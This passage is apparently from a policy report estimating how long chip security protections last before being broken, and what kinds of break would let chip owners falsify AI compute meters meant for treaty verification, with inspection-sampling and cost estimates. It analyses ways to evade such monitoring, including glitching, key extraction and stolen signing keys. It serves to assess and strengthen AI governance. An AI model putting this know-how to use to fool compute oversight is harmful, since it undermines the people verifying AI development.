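| AMD Secure Processor, Zen 3 Epyc (glitch) | Mar 2021 | Aug 2021 | 0.4 | Wires on the board | No | Per-chip |
| Nvidia mining limiter, RTX 3060 | Feb 2021 | May 2022 | 1.2 | Software | Only if owners update | Model-wide |
| AMD Secure Processor, Zen 2 Epyc (glitch) | Aug 2019 | Aug 2021 | 2.0 | Wires on the board | No | Per-chip |
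| AMD Secure Processor, Zen 1 Epyc (firmware) | Jun 2017 | Aug 2019 | 2.2 | Administrator rights | Yes, but old firmware still runs | Model-wide |
| Intel Management Engine 11 | Aug 2015 | Dec 2017 | 2.3 | Write access to flash | Yes, but old firmware still runs | Model-wide |
| Tegra X1 boot ROM | May 2015 | Apr 2018 | 2.9 | USB | No | Model-wide |
| AMD Secure Processor, Zen 1 Epyc (glitch) | Jun 2017 | Aug 2021 | 4.2 | Wires on the board | No | Per-chip |
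| Intel Apollo Lake fuse keys | Sep 2016 | Nov 2021 | 5.2 | Physical access | Partly | Per-chip |
| Tegra X2 boot ROM (glitch) | Jan 2016 | Aug 2021 | 5.6 | Wires on the board | No | Per-chip |
| AMD microcode check, Zen 1 Epyc | Jun 2017 | Mar 2025 | 7.7 | Administrator rights | Yes, by BIOS update | Model-wide |
| Apple A12 boot ROM | Sep 2018 | Jun 2026 | 7.7 | USB | No | Model-wide |
| Nvidia graphics-card firmware lock (partial) | Sep 2014 | 2023 | About 9 | Software | Unclear | Model-wide |
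| Tegra X2 recovery mode | Jan 2016 | Dec 2025 | 9.9 | USB | No | Model-wide |
| Xbox One boot ROM | Nov 2013 | Mar 2026 | 12.3 | Wires on the board | No | Per-chip |

The table dates the Tegra X2 from the month Nvidia introduced it. Products containing the chip went on sale later, so both of its intervals are somewhat too long. The mining limiter's interval runs to the full unlock, although Nvidia had accidentally disabled the limiter in a driver after 18 days. The table omits Intel's 2019 boot ROM flaw because it is unclear when anyone first demonstrated it publicly, and it omits TEE.fail because that attack read data outside the chip.

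The median of the fourteen intervals is 4.7 years. But some products appear more than once, and a product's protection has already failed at its first break. Counting each product only once leaves ten, with a median of 2.6 years. (Apollo Lake drops out because the 2017 flaw in Intel's engine affected it too.)

The worst break for a compute meter would work on every chip of a model and be impossible to fix. Three breaks in the table fit that description. They came after 2.9 years for the Tegra X1, 7.7 years for the Apple A12 and 9.9 years for the Tegra X2's recovery mode. In all three, the attacker sends data over USB to a recovery mode in the boot ROM.

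The Hacker News (2026) describes an attack on Apple's A12 chip by researchers at the company Paradigm Shift. The chip's USB controller could store incoming data in the wrong place. A separate unit should have confined the controller to its own area of memory, but Apple's boot ROM had left that unit in a mode that let everything through. Intel's engine had a similar gap at reset. The attack takes less than two seconds with a small circuit board and also works on the A13. The A14 appears to configure the unit correctly. The researchers did not show that they could break the Secure Enclave, the security processor that CNAS had called highly reliable, but they warned that control of the boot ROM might open new ways to attack it.

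### When the clock starts

The Tegra X1 first reached customers in the Shield TV, almost three years before its boot ROM flaw leaked. The Switch, which used the same chip, had been on sale for less than fourteen months when the leak happened. Far more people wanted to modify a games console than a set-top box, so the shorter interval is probably a better estimate of how long the boot ROM resisted serious attempts to break it.

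The range is wider for AMD's processors. Buhren and Krachenfels published one attack in August 2021, 4.2 years after Zen 1 was released, two years after Zen 2 and five months after Zen 3. Counting from 2013, when AMD introduced the Secure Processor, it took eight years for someone to publish this attack on AMD's design. But a customer who bought the newest processor could rely on it for five months, because the method already worked on its predecessors.

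Apple's earlier chips had the same problem. A 2019 exploit called checkm8 broke the boot ROM of every generation from the A5, released in 2011, to the A11, released in 2017. The boot ROM's protection had lasted over eight years on the A5 but only two on the A11.

A compute meter added to an existing security processor would therefore be protected for less time than the processor itself, because attackers could have studied the processor for years before the first metered chip went on sale.

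### Attention and selection

In December 2010 the hacking group fail0verflow compared how long consoles and other devices had lasted against hackers. *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010) gives times for eleven broken devices, from one day for the iPad to twelve months for the GameCube and the Xbox 360. The median is three months. Sony's PlayStation 3, which had been on sale for four years, was the exception.

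GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal* called those four years a period of "impenetrability", but the hackers counted only twelve months in their slides, starting when Sony closed the console. Sony had originally let owners install Linux on it, then left this feature out of a slimmer model and later removed it from the older ones. In a comment on Slashdot (2010), marcan, one of the speakers, wrote that almost nobody had studied the PlayStation 3 before Sony closed it, because the people capable of breaking it were "happy with Linux".

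Sony also made a simple mistake. The type of signature it used requires a fresh random number each time, but Sony reused the same one. Another Slashdot commenter explained that anyone who noticed this could calculate Sony's private key almost at once from two signatures. The console had lasted four years even though its signing method was easy to break for anyone who examined it.

*Playstation 3 Hacking*, an earlier version of the comparison, concluded instead that devices with better security had taken longer to break. This is probably also true. The Xbox 360 had many more protections than the Wii, which lasted one month. But the PlayStation 3 shows how a lack of interest can make a design look stronger than it is. The iPhone lasted one month according to the earlier version and eleven days according to the later one, so even a famous break may not have an agreed date.

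The median protection lasted three months in fail0verflow's 2010 list and 2.6 years in the newer one. Some protections did improve greatly, but the medians aren't directly comparable because the lists define a break differently. Fail0verflow counted any way of running unapproved software. By that standard the Switch 2 lasted sixteen months, although its boot ROM has no known break.

Both lists also leave out most of the protections that held. People write papers and give talks about the chips they broke, and seldom about the ones they failed to break. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* says that numerous attempts on the console had failed. If Gaasedelen had also given up, the Xbox One would not be in the table, and the median would be lower even though the console would have been more secure. A median taken only from broken products therefore tends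 to understate how long protections last.

### Breaks that stay private

Secrecy can make a protection seem to have lasted longer than it did, because someone may have broken it long before the break became public. Even hexkyz and SciresM, who wanted to publish, waited nearly three years to give their full account of breaking Nvidia's TSEC.

The best evidence on how long such secrets last comes from ordinary software. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, examined records of 207 exploits that a private group had built between 2002 and 2016. These used zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws for which the software's maker has not published a fix. For 127 of the exploits, the researchers could estimate how long the flaw stayed hidden after the group had found it:

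| Measure | Time from private discovery to public disclosure |
|---|---|
| A quarter had become public within | 1.5 years |
| Half had become public within | 5.1 years |
| A quarter stayed hidden for more than | 9.5 years |
| Average | 6.9 years |

The average has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. Ablon and Bogart found no statistically significant difference between open and closed source code, or between types of flaw. They estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.8 per cent of the flaws in such a collection in a typical year.

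If flaws in security processors followed the same pattern, an owner who found one could expect to use it for several years before anyone else published it. The comparison is loose, because the RAND data cover software and come from one group. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* calls the dataset small and potentially idiosyncratic. It adds that the study measured how often flaws became public, not how often another state's hackers found them in secret.

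A boot ROM flaw might stay useful even longer than the flaws in the study. Vulnerability researchers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits stopped working because the maker had rewritten the code for other reasons, and nobody can rewrite a boot ROM. The study classed thirteen flaws as "immortal" because the maker had stopped updating the product, and a boot ROM flaw is in the same position from the day the chip goes on sale.

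Flaws in popular products can become public sooner. Rival groups were working on the Switch, and the Tegra X1 flaw leaked only about three months after fail0verflow's 90-day disclosure period began. Owners of AI chips might have less competition in looking for flaws.

### Counting the products that have not been broken

Statisticians treat a product that is still unbroken as an incomplete observation. Nobody knows when it will break, but it has already survived for a known time, and an estimate should include that time. Ablon and Bogart did the same with exploits that were still secret when their study ended.

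The simplest version divides the number of breaks by the total years that all the products have been exposed:

yearly break rate = breaks ÷ product-years observed.

Here is an example with the boot ROMs of six consumer products, observed up to early December 2026:

| Boot ROM | First sale | Years observed | Publicly broken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegra X1 | May 2015 | 2.9 | Yes |
| Xbox One | Nov 2013 | 12.3 | Yes |
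| Apple A12 | Sep 2018 | 7.7 | Yes |
| Apple A14 | Oct 2020 | 6.1 | No |
| PlayStation 5 | Nov 2020 | 6.1 | No |
| Switch 2 | Jun 2025 | 1.5 | No |

For the three broken products alone, the rate is 3 ÷ 22.9, or 13 per cent a year. Including the three unbroken products lowers the estimate by more than a third, to 3 ÷ 36.6, or 8.2 per cent a year.

If the rate *r* stays constant, the chance of a public break within *t* years is 1 − *e*^(−*rt*). At 8.2 per cent a year, a boot ROM has a 34 per cent chance of a public break within five years. A constant rate fitted the RAND data reasonably well, but it may not fit chips, because interest in a console is probably greatest soon after launch, while the tools for attacking it keep improving.

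Three breaks are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. The standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.7 to 24 per cent a year, which puts the chance of a break within five years between 8 and 70 per cent. The choice of dates matters much less. Counting the Tegra X1's time from the release of the Switch raises the rate only to 8.6 per cent a year. Counting the PlayStation 5 as broken when its ROM keys reportedly leaked would raise it to 11 per cent.

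The confidence interval also assumes that the six products are a fair sample, but they are not, because all six are well known and have clear dates. Adding hundreds of obscure chips that nobody has attacked would push the rate close to zero, but that would not help much in estimating the risk to a chip that somebody badly wants to break. The rate should count only the years in which capable people were trying to break a chip, and nobody records those years.

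Makers' own claims need similar care. Intel's *Breaking the Root of Trust* says that outsiders have found no flaws in the basic security guarantees of its latest platforms, while AMD disclosed ten hardware flaws that outsiders had found in its newest ones. Intel excluded most side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect signs such as timing, because it considers them often impractical. TEE.fail nevertheless extracted attestation keys from machines protected by Intel's Trust Domain Extensions. Intel's platforms count as unbroken only if attacks by someone with access to the motherboard are excluded, and an assessment of a compute meter would have to include those attacks.

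### AI and the speed of finding flaws

All these estimates rest mainly on attacks by people who had little help from AI. In 2026 AI models from two companies independently found the same serious flaw in EDK II, the open-source code that most hardware makers use to build the firmware that starts a computer. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that the flaw dated from April 2008. Google's security team found it in May with a system based on its Gemini models, and an unreleased Anthropic model found it in early September. The project that maintains EDK II published an advisory on 22 October, with a severity score of 9.5 out of 10.

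The flaw was in the code that lets a computer load its operating system over a network. Oversized error messages could overflow a fixed-size area of memory, much as an oversized file had in Intel's Management Engine. In Google's laboratory test, a computer with Secure Boot switched on started an unsigned operating system.

*Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, maintainers had revised this code four times, auditors had reviewed it, and fuzzing projects, which feed a program large amounts of malformed data, had tested it. But that part of EDK II had been without a designated maintainer since mid-2023, so neglect may also help explain why the mistake lasted.

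The two discoveries came about four months apart, after eighteen years in which nobody had reported the flaw. One case can't establish a new rate, but it suggests that the RAND figure of 5.8 per cent a year may now be too low. Ablon and Bogart had noted that even deeply buried flaws could turn up repeatedly if many researchers used the same methods, as companies and attackers would if they ran similar models on the same code. A break might then stay secret for less time, which would help the operators of a compute meter as long as they could still repair the meter.

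Boot ROMs are harder for AI to examine than EDK II, because their makers rarely publish the code. An attacker first has to copy the ROM out of a chip, often by glitching. A model could then search it for mistakes, which is easier because boot ROMs are short. AI has already helped in related work on the Xbox One and the Switch 2.

AI may be less good at finding mistakes in the circuits themselves. Arteris' *AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery* points out that models have far less hardware design than software to learn from. It counts fewer than 900 archived designs on OpenCores, a site for open-source hardware, compared with 395 million public software repositories on GitHub. Arteris sells hardware security tools, so it has an interest in the subject, but the shortage is real. It would matter more for flaws like the one in the A12's USB controller than for ordinary programming mistakes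 in a boot ROM. In *AI-Accelerated Software Security Vulnerability Discovery*, Kuehlmann (2026), who runs Arteris' security business, also reports that Google has confirmed the first case of an attacker using a zero-day exploit developed with AI.

The same tools can help chip makers. Anthropic's model also wrote a fix for EDK II, along with tests and corrections for older versions, and the company's researchers checked this work before sending the fix to the maintainers. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could still take months to reach computers in use, because each manufacturer has to release its own update. Chip makers would have to use these tools to check a boot ROM before manufacture. This should be practical, since they have the source code and the program is small, but no chip maker appears to have published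 results from such a review.

For chips already sold, AI can probably only raise the break rate. Nobody has measured by how much, but doubling the rate in the example would raise the chance of a public break within five years from 34 to 56 per cent. New chips could last longer if their makers use AI to remove simple mistakes before manufacture. But the maker has to finish its review before production, while the owner can search the same ROM again with each better model.

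## What each kind of break would do to a compute meter

A compute meter could recover from some kinds of break but not others. The table lists six kinds and assumes that the chips' owner is willing to cheat.

| Break | Are false readings possible? | Could the verifier notice? | Can trust return without new chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchable firmware flaw | Yes, while the flawed version runs | Not from the attestation, until someone discloses the flaw | Yes, with a patch and new keys |
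| Firmware downgrade | Yes, if the old version has a suitable flaw | Yes, if each version has its own key | Yes, if each version has its own key |
| Boot ROM flaw | Yes, on every chip of the model | Probably not from the chip's own reports | Usually not |
| Per-chip glitch | Yes, on each glitched chip | Perhaps, by inspecting the chip | Not on a chip that has lost its root secret |
| Extracted attestation key | Yes, even if the meter itself still works | Not from the signature | Only if the secret behind the key is still safe |
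| Stolen firmware-signing key | Yes, on every chip that trusts the key | Only if code signed with another key measures the firmware | Only if the chips can switch to a new key and prove it |

### Firmware flaws and downgrades

A patchable firmware flaw does the least lasting damage. The owner could use it to make the meter sign a number that is too low, and the attestation would look normal because the chip had loaded genuine firmware. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's protection for virtual machines, explains that an attestation report describes the initial state and cannot reflect a later exploit.

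Once the maker has issued a patch, the verifier can insist on trust recovery, but the owner may delay the update. If chips need a regular licence to keep running, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that the licence should state the oldest firmware version allowed. With three-month licences, an owner could still put off an update for up to three months. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for monitoring AI training, warns that an owner might install the update only shortly before an inspection. Chips may therefore need to attest to the update earlier.

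Downgrading the firmware brings back flaws that an update had fixed. The verifier can identify and reject records from the old firmware only if the processor's keys are tied to the firmware version. AMD's first Epyc processors lacked such keys.

Versioned keys do not reveal what a chip did while it ran old firmware and sent no records. That period would look the same as if the chip had been switched off, so the verifier would need an explanation for every gap. *Technical Options* proposes that each chip send a frequent "all OK" signal, and that somebody investigate any chip that stops sending it.

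### Breaks below the firmware

A boot ROM flaw lets the owner make the chip sign both a false reading and a false statement about its firmware. New keys may not help, and Intel could no longer promise to restore trust in its flawed chips securely.

The verifier could respond by assuming that every affected chip had worked at full capacity all the time, or by demanding that the owner switch the chips off. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a treaty regime in which unverifiable hardware is powered off and monitors continuously confirm that it stays off. Under either response, honest owners would lose the use of their chips because of somebody else's discovery. An honest owner who found such a flaw would therefore have a reason not to report it.

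If a glitch gives the owner control only until the next restart, the owner has to repeat it, probably with an implant that an inspector could find. If it reveals the chip's root secret, the owner needs to do it only once and can put the chip back in service without an implant. That chip's records will never be reliable again. The other chips in the fleet are unaffected, but the verifier may not know which chips those are.

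An owner who extracted the meter's attestation key could use it to sign a false count and send that to the verifier, even while the meter itself kept an accurate one. The verifier might notice if it received two conflicting records from one chip, but the owner controls the network connection and could withhold the true record.

One stolen key doesn't have to compromise the whole fleet if the verifier keeps a list of the chips and checks every record against it. The maker's certificate ties an attestation key to its chip's identifier, even after someone steals the key (Sakurai 2026, *TEE Anchor*).

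Sakurai proposes that organisations certify the chips in their own guarded buildings, so that customers can reject a machine that an attacker has at home. This helps cloud customers, but it assumes that attackers cannot reach the organisation's machines. A compute meter doesn't meet that assumption, because the chip's owner has access to it and may be the attacker. A treaty body could still use the proposal's method for withdrawing trust, in which an organisation keeps its own list and can reject a chip immediately. Revocation normally starts with a report to the chip's maker, which may take time to act.

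### A stolen signing key

A stolen firmware-signing key, unlike the Windows certificates taken from Nvidia in 2022, would let an owner install a dishonest meter on the whole fleet. Attestation is a weak defence here because it also depends on trusted signers. *TrustMee* (2026), a design for checking attestation evidence, cannot detect false endorsements from a compromised signer, and the paper describes this as a general problem for attestation systems.

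The best protection is to require several signatures, as Petrie suggested for licences. *Technical Options* describes a meter that accepts an update only if a set number of parties, such as three out of five, have signed it. Major changes could require more signatures than small ones. But the same rule could delay an urgent patch, especially if the signers included the state whose chips needed it.

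### When did the cheating start?

After any of these breaks, the verifier has to decide which old records to believe. If somebody may have copied a key at any time, every record made since an outsider last received a reliable copy of the records is in doubt.

Suppose a fleet has been running for 36 months when a researcher discloses a way to copy its attestation keys. The verifier has received a copy of the records at the end of each month. An investigation finds that the owner could have used the break as early as 14 months before the disclosure.

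The records for the first 22 months are still reliable, because nobody could have forged them at the time and the owner cannot alter copies that the verifier already holds. The last 14 months are in doubt. The doubtful period could be almost 15 months if the break became usable partway through a month, because the verifier's last reliable copy would date from the end of the month before.

Without outside copies, all 36 months would be in doubt, because the owner could rewrite the early records and sign them again with the stolen key. Linking the records with hashes would not prevent this, because an owner with the signing key could rebuild the entire log. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) describes a hash-linked log for hardware measurements, in which a change to one entry is evident from the others. Alpay and Başaran acknowledge that their log needs a hardware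 root of trust against a privileged attacker, and in this example that root has already failed.

The verifier could collect copies more often. In Shavit's proposal, a chip can send a signed hash of its logged data to a server that the verifier trusts, and must wait for an acknowledgement before it resumes work. A hash is small, so the chip could send one many times a month. This would remove most of the extra month of doubt but none of the 14 months, because the owner could have sent false records throughout that time.

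The copies from those 14 months would still have some value as a record of what the owner had claimed at the time. The owner could not later change the story to fit an electricity bill or a whistleblower's account.

A large fleet could do a lot of computation in 14 months. Shavit's calculations use a peak rate of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for an H100. At that rate, 10,000 chips could do about 3.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 14 months, or 37 times the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold in the EU AI Act. Even one month would allow 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Real training runs fall short of the peak, but not by enough to keep such a fleet under the threshold for 14 months.

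The investigation may also fail to establish a starting date. A flaw in one firmware version could not have been used before the maker released that version, and the date of a break-in at the maker may be the earliest that a stolen key could have been used. But a boot ROM flaw has been there since the chip was made, so the owner might have found it in the first week, and then the monthly copies would not help. Most of the software flaws in Ablon and Bogart's study stayed secret for longer than 14 months, so the example may be optimistic.

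### The effort across 10,000 chips

The fastest attack that *faulTPM* reported on an AMD machine took about two hours. If breaking a metered AI chip took two hours of skilled work, and the work had to be repeated on each chip, a fleet of 10,000 would take 20,000 hours, or about ten person-years at 2,000 working hours a year.

Once a model-wide break works on one chip, repeating it on others of the same model takes little work. hexkyz and SciresM spent 300 to 400 hours on their final attack on Nvidia's TSEC. Spread over 10,000 chips, that would be about two minutes per chip, and installing the result could be as simple as an ordinary software update.

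*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that editing or probing thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible, even for a state. This is probably true of methods that cut into the chip in a laboratory. But glitching is much cheaper, and anyone who can buy 10,000 AI chips can pay ten engineers for a year. The cost could also fall, because much of the attack on AMD's processors was already automated and the *faulTPM* researchers thought they could automate the manual tuning too. At half an hour per chip, glitching all 10,000 would take two and a half person-years.

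The need for secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle than wages. *Technical Options* expects a company that cheats its own government to involve only a few trusted employees, because anyone involved might become a whistleblower. It also expects such a company to tamper with only a small number of chips, which the company could report as lost if an inspector asked for them. But larger conspiracies happen. The paper cites Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which involved dozens of employees.

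A cheating owner may not need to alter the whole fleet. At two hours each, altering 500 chips, or 5 per cent of the fleet, would take 1,000 hours, half a year's work for one person. At the peak rate, those chips could do 10<sup>25</sup> operations in less than eight months.

### Inspecting a sample

Inspectors could look for altered chips without checking all 10,000. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests that they choose chips at random by their identifiers, ask the data centre for access to them, and examine the chosen chips for tampering. It recommends short notice and random timing to prevent cover-ups.

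Let *f* be the share of chips that the owner has altered, *d* the chance that an inspection spots an altered chip, and *n* the number inspected. Each inspection has a chance *f* × *d* of finding tampering, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *f* × *d*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Share altered (*f*) | Chance of spotting an altered chip (*d*) | Chance that 60 inspections find tampering | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
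|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 95% | 59 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 78% | 119 |
| 1% | 1 | 45% | 299 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 26% | 598 |

Checking this many chips is manageable. Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 a year, so 60 would take about three weeks. The sample size needed depends heavily on the share of chips that have been altered, but hardly at all on the size of the fleet, as long as the sample is a small part of it.

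Shavit derives a similar formula for catching a whole training run, where inspectors need to find one chip that took part in the run and logged evidence of it. If an owner had 100,000 H100s, inspectors would have to check about 770 a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of roughly 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

The formula assumes that draws are independent, so the result of one inspection does not affect the chance of success in the next. Random selection partly ensures this, if the owner cannot swap chips or withhold the altered ones. Checking serial numbers helps, and inspectors should treat a missing chip as suspicious.

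The chance of spotting an altered chip is a bigger problem. An owner would probably use the same method on every chip they altered, and inspectors would either know how to recognise it or not. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that they can always recognise it and a 50 per cent chance that they never can. If 5 per cent of the chips were altered, 60 inspections would find tampering only about 48 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent if each altered chip inspected had an independent 50 per cent chance of being spotted. More inspections could never raise the 48 per cent figure above 50 per cent.

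Shavit is fairly optimistic about spotting tampering, because most hardware attacks damage the chip in ways that are almost impossible to hide. Some glitching attacks on AMD's and Intel's chips are exceptions, because they needed no soldering. Inspectors might therefore learn more from a sealed case around the board than from the chip. *Technical Options* considers tamper-evident cases sufficient for verification if owners could not open many of them unnoticed. It suggests borrowing seals and round-the-clock cameras from nuclear monitoring, although it notes that people can apparently defeat some older seals.

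A break that needs only software may leave no visible trace. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) gives the example of ÆPIC Leak, a processor flaw that let an attacker steal secrets from running programs and forge attestations without touching the hardware. Then *d* is zero, and inspectors have no chance of finding tampering, however many chips they examine.

The verifier would then need evidence from outside the chip, such as its electricity use. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* tested how much hidden work a trusted power meter could rule out on Nvidia's A100. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. The method is weak because the energy needed for each operation depends on the number format, the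 data and the chip's voltage, all of which the owner controls.

The limit fell to 5.9 per cent under the tightest conditions, where the verifier could also rerun the declared work at a known operating point. This is a large improvement, but 5.9 per cent of the example fleet's capacity over 14 months is still about 2.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, more than twice the EU threshold.

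## How far the record carries over to AI chips

A pessimist about compute meters could argue as follows:

1. A compute meter would rest on a security processor like the ones researchers have broken.
2. Small teams with modest budgets broke them.
3. Owners of AI chips, some of them states, have more to gain from a break than those teams did.
4. Some breaks work on every chip of a model.
5. So nobody should rely on a meter alone for the whole working life of a chip.

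The conclusion is modest enough that a verifier could still use a meter as one kind of evidence among several, or trust it for only a year or two. Even so, every premise has objections, and some of them are good.

### Would a new meter use similar processors?

Engineers building a meter now do not have to copy the processors of 2015. OpenTitan and Caliptra are much smaller than Intel's engine, and anyone can review their designs. Intel has closed the gap at reset and added anti-rollback and a glitch detector. Nvidia has been replacing its Falcon processors with cores based on RISC-V, an open instruction set. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* cites a report of 10 to 40 such cores on each graphics chip. It adds that the cores' security code appears to be formally verified, meaning engineers have proved mathematically that it meets its specification.

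These changes would have prevented some of the failures. A careful outside reviewer would probably have noticed that Intel's BUP copied a file without checking its length. But an instruction set is the list of commands a processor understands, so RISC-V does not by itself prevent the kind of mistakes Nvidia made in Falcon's secure ROM. Nvidia has also published too little to show how much of the security work the new cores do. And a proof about code assumes that the processor runs the code correctly, but a glitch makes it run incorrectly. Gaasedelen broke the Xbox One's boot ROM even though it was short and had no known coding mistake.

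An open design also doesn't guarantee that the factory built what the designers published. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) points out that today's protected environments rely on the manufacturer being honest. *Technical Options* suggests comparing the design with scans of randomly chosen chips, but *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single technique gives enough protection.

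Better designs would also take years. *Technical Options* estimates that chip makers would need one to four years to build a meter into all the leading designs, and that the new chips would need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace the old ones in frontier AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Anyone who wants a meter sooner would have to add it to existing chips, and the quickest way would be to install it as firmware on the processors already there. The pessimist is therefore almost certainly right about a meter deployed in the next few years, but may be wrong about one designed for the 2030s.

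### Are AI chips too difficult for small teams?

An AI chip is in some ways a harder target than a console. O'Gara and colleagues note that chip features are shrinking and the layers of wiring are multiplying, which makes a particular circuit harder to find and reach. AI chips also cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so few hobbyists can afford to ruin one.

The same complexity makes it harder for inspectors to find hidden changes. O'Gara and colleagues add that electron microscopes and focused ion beams, which can image and edit circuits, are getting cheaper, and that the chip industry needs such tools to diagnose its own faults. Most of the attacks in this record did not cut into the chip, and transistor size makes little difference to attacks that send an oversized file or disturb the power supply.

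The high price of AI chips would not stop an owner with 10,000 of them from sacrificing a few. It could even help a dishonest owner by keeping away the hobbyists and academics who publish what they find. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) recommends a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of today's AI chips, which would attract some of those people.

States could also put far more people on an attack than the two who worked out how to take over the secure ROM in Nvidia's TSEC. *Technical Options* says a state might use hundreds of specialists if it cheated on a treaty in secret, and thousands if it broke the treaty openly.

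### Would owners dare to cheat?

Someone who modifies a console risks little more than a ban from online games, but an AI company caught falsifying its meter could be fined, lose customers and see its managers prosecuted. Its chips are also in a few large buildings that inspectors can visit. To gain much, it would have to cheat on hundreds or thousands of chips without any employee reporting it.

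Suppose cheating is worth *G* to an owner, who would lose *L* if caught, and the chance of being caught is *p*. Cheating pays on average if

*G* > *p* × *L*.

If the gain is $1 billion and the penalty $4 billion, inspectors need more than a 25 per cent chance of catching the owner to deter cheating. An imperfect meter could help them reach that. *Technical Options* similarly argues that a security mechanism only has to make cheating cost more than it is worth for most owners in most circumstances.

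The chance of detection, *p*, may be tiny for a software break that leaves no trace on the chip. If it is 1 per cent, the penalty in this example would have to exceed $100 billion.

Penalties also work less well against states, because no court can easily punish them. *Technical Options* cites the Biological Weapons Convention as a treaty that made secret violations less attractive without perfect verification. The convention is a poor example, because it has no routine inspections and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after signing it.

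AI chips may not stay in a few places, either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites startups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, over ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether this method can keep up with the largest models, but if it can, inspectors will have to visit many more buildings.

### Would a break come before the chips retire?

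A break that works on every chip of a model matters most if somebody finds it while the chips are still in use. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI chips last about three years, or that owners upgrade every two. If each generation fixes the flaws of the last, attackers have to start again. If chip makers also use a variety of designs, one break affects only part of the world's supply.

The best objection to the pessimist's argument is that only one of the three unfixable, model-wide breaks in the record, the Tegra X1's, came within four years of the chip's first sale.

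But attackers seldom start from nothing, as they showed by quickly breaking AMD's Zen 3. Old AI chips also keep working after they fall behind the frontier, and a country that cannot buy new ones has a strong reason to keep them running. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that retiring a flawed chip model early could mean replacing millions of expensive chips.

Retirement does not settle the old records either, because the owner may have found a flaw years before anyone published it.

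A state might also create a model-wide break on purpose. *Hardware-Level Governance* considers this a more serious threat than tampering with individual chips, because a back door added during design or manufacture would affect a whole production run. *Technical Options* points out that states party to a treaty might even help design the meter. None of the public breaks happened this way, so the record can't be used to estimate how likely a deliberate break is.

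The argument therefore supports its modest conclusion, at least for meters built on existing processors, but it does not show that a meter would be useless. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls the security problems of on-chip verification "severe, unsolved", but treats on-chip verification as one of six layers. The other five observe the chips from outside.

### How hostile is the owner?

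How far the record carries over depends largely on who owns the chips. In *Secure, Governable Chips*, Onni Aarne and co-authors distinguish three settings by how much the owner would spend on an attack and how much the owner fears being caught.

In a minimally adversarial setting, owners spend little on tampering and very much want to avoid being caught. A cloud company with a good reputation and a domestic regulator might fit this description. Existing security processors would probably be adequate here if the maker fixes flaws quickly and the chips refuse old firmware. The mining limiter is still a warning, because once NiceHash had done the work, anyone could remove the limit by running a program. Unlike the miners, though, a regulated company would have reason to fear being caught.

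Covertly adversarial owners will spend a lot of money but want to avoid being caught. *Technical Options* puts companies that deceive their own government in this group, along with states that secretly violate a treaty. The record is discouraging here because the equipment for many of the attacks would cost such an owner very little. A meter on an existing processor could be useful only if combined with inspections and measurements from outside the chip.

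CNAS suggests that tamper-evident chips, on which any tampering leaves a lasting mark, could be secure enough where inspectors can occasionally visit. *Hardware-Level Governance* also favours this standard and compares it to nuclear inspections. Tamper evidence would help against implants and opened cases, but not against a flaw like the Tegra X1's, because exploiting it left no trace.

Openly adversarial owners will spend very large sums and do not care who finds out. A meter that only reports is of little use against them, because they can stop sending its records. The chip would have to stop working when someone interfered with it. Nothing in the record suggests that a protection could last long against such an owner. Even the Xbox One's designers did not try to stop attackers who had a semiconductor laboratory. According to *Technical Options*, states can probably defeat the best enclosures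 available today, though nobody knows what it would cost them per chip.

An owner can also become more hostile. A country that buys chips as an ally in 2027 may be a rival by 2030, and its chips will still have the boot ROM designed for an ally. CNAS proposes starting in the easier settings and tying export licences to a chip's security features and destination. This is sensible for the first sale, but it cannot strengthen a chip that has already been exported.

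### Sealing the chip

One proposed remedy is to put the chip in a secure enclosure. A tamper-responsive enclosure goes further than a tamper-evident one by erasing the chip's keys or disabling the chip when someone breaks in. Engineers can also derive a key from the enclosure's electrical properties. Drilling a hole would change those properties, so the chip could no longer produce the right key.

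The best evidence that enclosures work comes from small devices that banks and others use to protect cryptographic keys. *Technical Options* counts four products, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government security standard. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, though researchers broke an older IBM device.

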